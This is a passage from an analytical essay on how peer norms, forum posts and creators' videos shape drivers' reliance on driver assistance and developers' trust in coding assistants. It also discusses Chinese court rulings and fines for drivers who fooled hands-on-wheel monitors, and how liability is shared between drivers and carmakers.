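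Even a small minority can be persuasive if it seems to be growing. Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton told some café customers that 30% of Americans had started trying to eat less meat, and told others only that 30% were trying to. In the first group, 34% ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% in the second. Headlines about drivers who are "now" filming themselves, or who "can't stop" falling asleep, describe this kind of trend.

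None of these experiments involved driver assistance, chatbots or agents, and people may be less willing to copy a habit that could kill them than one that poses no risk to them. Still, people who write warnings could easily avoid the problem by describing one driver and what happened to him, without saying that such cases are common. If most users behave safely, they could publish that too. Tesla, for example, could tell owners what share of drivers finished the month without a strike, though that figure would include drivers who avoided strikes by using steering-wheel weights.

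Some products make a descriptive norm visible without anyone writing a message. In China, cars can show a small blue light when driver assistance is on. A Beijing owner told 环球网, a Chinese news site, that he sometimes sees three or four of these lights around him at a junction and that more and more of his friends seem to use the feature. He said they tell each other in owners' groups which stretches of road it handles best. This advice is useful because it ties trust in the system to particular roads. The light shows only that the system is on, not whether anyone is supervising it, and industry insiders say that some drivers wrongly believe the light shifts responsibility to the carmaker.

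### Putting other users' judgements into the tool

If people are going to rely on one another's experience anyway, an AI developer could present that experience more informatively. After the interviews described earlier, Cheng and colleagues showed mock-ups of features for doing this to 11 software developers who had used GitHub Copilot. The sessions took place in August 2022 and lasted about an hour each.

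One mock-up was a window that a programmer could open beside suggested code. It showed how many other users had received the suggestion, what percentage had accepted, edited or rejected it, whether the code had passed later tests, and how many people had liked it. It also showed users' job titles. The other mock-up was a collection of short video clips of people using Copilot, which the software would record automatically just before and after a suggestion.

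Most reactions were favourable, but one is worrying. A participant who saw that 578 people had come across the same snippet said he would "definitely have more trust" in Copilot, and imagined deciding to "take advantage of it as well" because the others had used it. But he didn't know whether the code had worked for them.

Other participants saw this difficulty. One said that if the code had a bug in his case, it was "100 percent fail for me", however many people had accepted it. He mainly wanted to know how similar their problem was to his. Another often asked Copilot for code that he never meant to keep, so his rejections were not evidence of the code's quality. Participants wanted to see why people had edited or rejected a suggestion, and what relevant experience those people had rather than their job titles.

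Participants also had practical objections. Opening a separate window would interrupt their work, and they could not tell whether a clip was worth watching before clicking on it. One worried about what the company would learn about his performance. Another pointed out that recordings could expose access keys. One participant expected a feed of impressive clips to raise people's expectations and a feed of failures to put them off, so an official collection could distort trust much as YouTube does.

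The researchers were exploring ideas and did not test whether the features made anyone's trust more accurate. A usage counter would be especially risky for agents. If ordinary users approved a dangerous command as often as Anthropic's testers did, a counter beside the prompt would show "86% of users approved this", which looks like a recommendation. Comparing the command with others would be more informative. Users normally reject about 3% of permission requests, so the command's 13.6% rejection rate would be more than four times the usual and a good reason to look again.

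#### Failures, moderators and creators

Developers could also publish failures beside successes. A developer often knows how many tasks its agent has run, and forum members know what went wrong in some of them. Together they could produce a page for each version listing the known kinds of failure and their rough rates. Unreported failures would probably make the rates too low.

Moderators can change what a newcomer sees first without deleting anything. In the 2018 thread about the steering-wheel weight, a moderator could have pinned the safer suggestion of a separate seat position for Autopilot, along with the software version, directly under the photograph. Removing the thread would have hidden the photograph, but also the objections to it and the owner's complaint about a faulty sensor.

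Creators respond to what a company rewards. Tesla encouraged testers to be selective about what they shared. A company could instead offer early access to people who agree to publish every attempt at a route, including those where they had to take over, as Galileo Russell did under Seattle's monorail. Viewers might find these videos dull, and the company would have to put up with embarrassing ones. No one seems to have run a trial of any of these measures.

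### The driver in the passenger seat

At about 1.15 a.m. on September 13, 2025, a man surnamed Wang drove away from his housing compound in Zhejiang province after drinking. He set a destination, switched on the car's Level 2 driver assistance, and used a device he had fitted to make the car register a hand on the wheel. Then he moved to the passenger seat and went to sleep. At 1.37 the car stopped in the road near its destination. Passers-by found it blocking the way and called the police.

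A test showed that Wang was drunk. A court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and 15 days in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan (about $580), according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). On February 13, 2026, the Supreme People's Court published the judgment as a guiding case, which lower courts are to consult when deciding similar cases.

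The court had to decide whether Wang, who was asleep in the passenger seat, was driving. It reasoned that a Level 2 system cannot drive safely on every road and only assists the driver, so whoever switches it on is still driving. Wang had driven improperly by fitting the device and changing seats, but he was still the driver. The People's Daily report *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!最高法首发指导性案例* (魏哲哲, 2026) adds that drivers call such devices 智驾神器, roughly "smart-driving wonder gadgets".

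Wang's crime depended on the alcohol as well as the device. Under the court's rule, a sober person using the same device would still be responsible as the driver, but might face only an ordinary traffic penalty if nobody was hurt.

Another guiding case from the same day concerns people who encourage drunk driving. The court held that someone who tricks or goads another person into driving drunk can be an accomplice if the circumstances are serious, but someone who merely says "you won't get caught" or "you haven't had much" need not be. No court appears to have applied this distinction to driver assistance. If one did, most forum members who recommend a weight would probably escape punishment, while a person who set out to talk a reluctant owner into using one might not.

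### Fines and reprimands

Chinese police also punished sober drivers in 2026. A man in Shanghai who had been using his phone with both hands off the wheel told officers that his sense of safety had become more and more blurred, according to 央视新闻's *高速上方向盘脱手用“智驾” 男子被处罚* (2026). In 郭一鹏's *车在“智驾”人在“梦乡”* (2026), a driver near Fuyang slept while his car occupied the overtaking lane. In 央广网's *把一家人交给“智驾”？高速上他直接躺倒就睡！* (2026), a driver near Qingdao had his family with him, including a child under 12 in the front passenger seat. He had closed his eyes or played with his phone on several earlier drives, and thought it was safe because the road was smooth and traffic was light.

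The creator in 三言财经's *开着“智驾”双手离盘拍视频，交警找上门了* (2026) had posted videos on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, in which he ate with one hand and filmed himself with the other.

| Place | What the driver did | How police found out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Used a phone with both hands off the wheel | Police drone | 200 yuan and 3 penalty points |
| Near Fuyang | Slept at the wheel | Another motorist filmed him and called | 200 yuan and 3 penalty points |
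| Liuzhou | Posted videos of hands-off driving | A viewer complained | Reprimand and an order to take the videos down |
| Near Qingdao | Lay back and slept | Someone reported the car | A penalty of unstated size |

In three of the four cases, a member of the public alerted the police. Telling users this is better than giving them another count of sleeping drivers, because it shows that other people disapprove enough to act. The Liuzhou order also removed clips that others might have imitated, though creators may have learned from it to keep such drives off the internet rather than to hold the wheel.

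A fine of 200 yuan deters few people if they are unlikely to be caught. Suppose police catch a driver on one hands-off trip in 1,000. The average fine is then 0.2 yuan a trip, about three US cents. Someone who makes 40 such trips a month would be caught roughly once every two years and get three points each time. Chinese drivers lose their licence, at least until they retrain, if they collect 12 points in a year, so this driver would be unlikely to lose his. If police caught him on one trip in 20, he would reach 12 points in about two months.

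Roadside cameras could make that possible. Several people claimed in late 2026 that Shanghai police had begun using cameras to catch hands-off drivers, and one said that officers had shown him a photograph from an overhead gantry, according to IT之家's *上海交警开始利用摄像头查处“使用辅助驾驶时双手脱离方向盘”* (2026). A steering-wheel weight can fool the car's own sensor, but a camera outside the car can still show that the driver's hands are in his lap. However, such cameras would photograph every driver to find a few. Nobody appears to have published figures on hands-off driving before and after the penalties, so it is unclear whether the penalties have had much effect.

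### Who should answer for misuse

People who blame users argue that the users knew the rules and chose to break them, which is convincing in Wang's case. Anyone who uses a device to fool a monitor knows that the car is checking for a driver, so Wang could hardly complain that an advertisement had misled him about that.

A fatal crash in Texas also shows why it is risky to blame the software too soon. A Tesla ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver said the car had been on Autopilot. Her family sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). US crash investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). In 2023, a California jury cleared Tesla over another fatal crash, in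 which the company disputed that Autopilot was on.

The opposing argument is that carmakers profit from misuse they can foresee and have helped popularize. California's judge accepted part of this argument when he found the name "Autopilot" unlawful. Federal judge Vince Chhabria also accepted part of it, in a case about a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph in February 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. In May 2025 Chhabria dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed facts, but called the name misleading and let the family pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation based partly on Musk's public statements, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

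Tesla settled on confidential terms before a jury could decide whether those statements had misled the driver (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026). It also settled a case over a fatal 2023 crash involving FSD (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). A settlement is not an admission of fault, but it means that owners never see the evidence a trial would have made public, while clips of uneventful trips remain online.

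In 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash and ordered the company to pay $243 million. The jury held the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, two-thirds responsible. A judge refused to overturn the award in February 2026.

Chinese courts can divide civil responsibility in the same way. 法治周末 reports that a 2026 Supreme People's Court opinion lets victims claim from both the driver and the carmaker when a defect and a driver's mistake together cause a crash. Tian gives the example of a driver who falls asleep in a car that should have sounded an alarm but didn't. Buyers can also sue over misleading claims about how automated a car is. But traffic penalties fall entirely on the driver. If a Level 2 system runs a red light, the driver gets the points and the fine, and no rule lets the police pass them on to the manufacturer.

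Dividing responsibility makes sense because each party can prevent crashes in a way the other can't, the driver by staying awake and the carmaker by improving the monitor in every car. Suppose a better monitor costs $100 per car and would prevent one crash in every 100,000 cars, with damages of $20 million. It would avoid an average of $200 in damages per car. A carmaker that expects to pay a third of the damages would save only $67 per car, so it has no financial reason to fit the monitor. It would have one if it expected to pay more than half. Punitive damages, which punish a company on top of compensating the victim, can also give it a financial reason.

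If the driver used a defeat device, the carmaker's share of the responsibility should usually be smaller, but not zero if the company could have foreseen that drivers would use one. A pedestrian hit by the car did not choose the device or read the advertisement.

It is harder to hold a company responsible for a norm than for an advertisement. A family that sues over an advertisement can try to show that the driver saw it and believed it. If he instead learned to sleep at the wheel from 200 owners' clips, nobody can say which clip persuaded him, even if Tesla reposted a few of them after the US regulator had objected to such posts. No court appears to have ruled on whether reposting a customer's video makes a company liable for the people who copy it.
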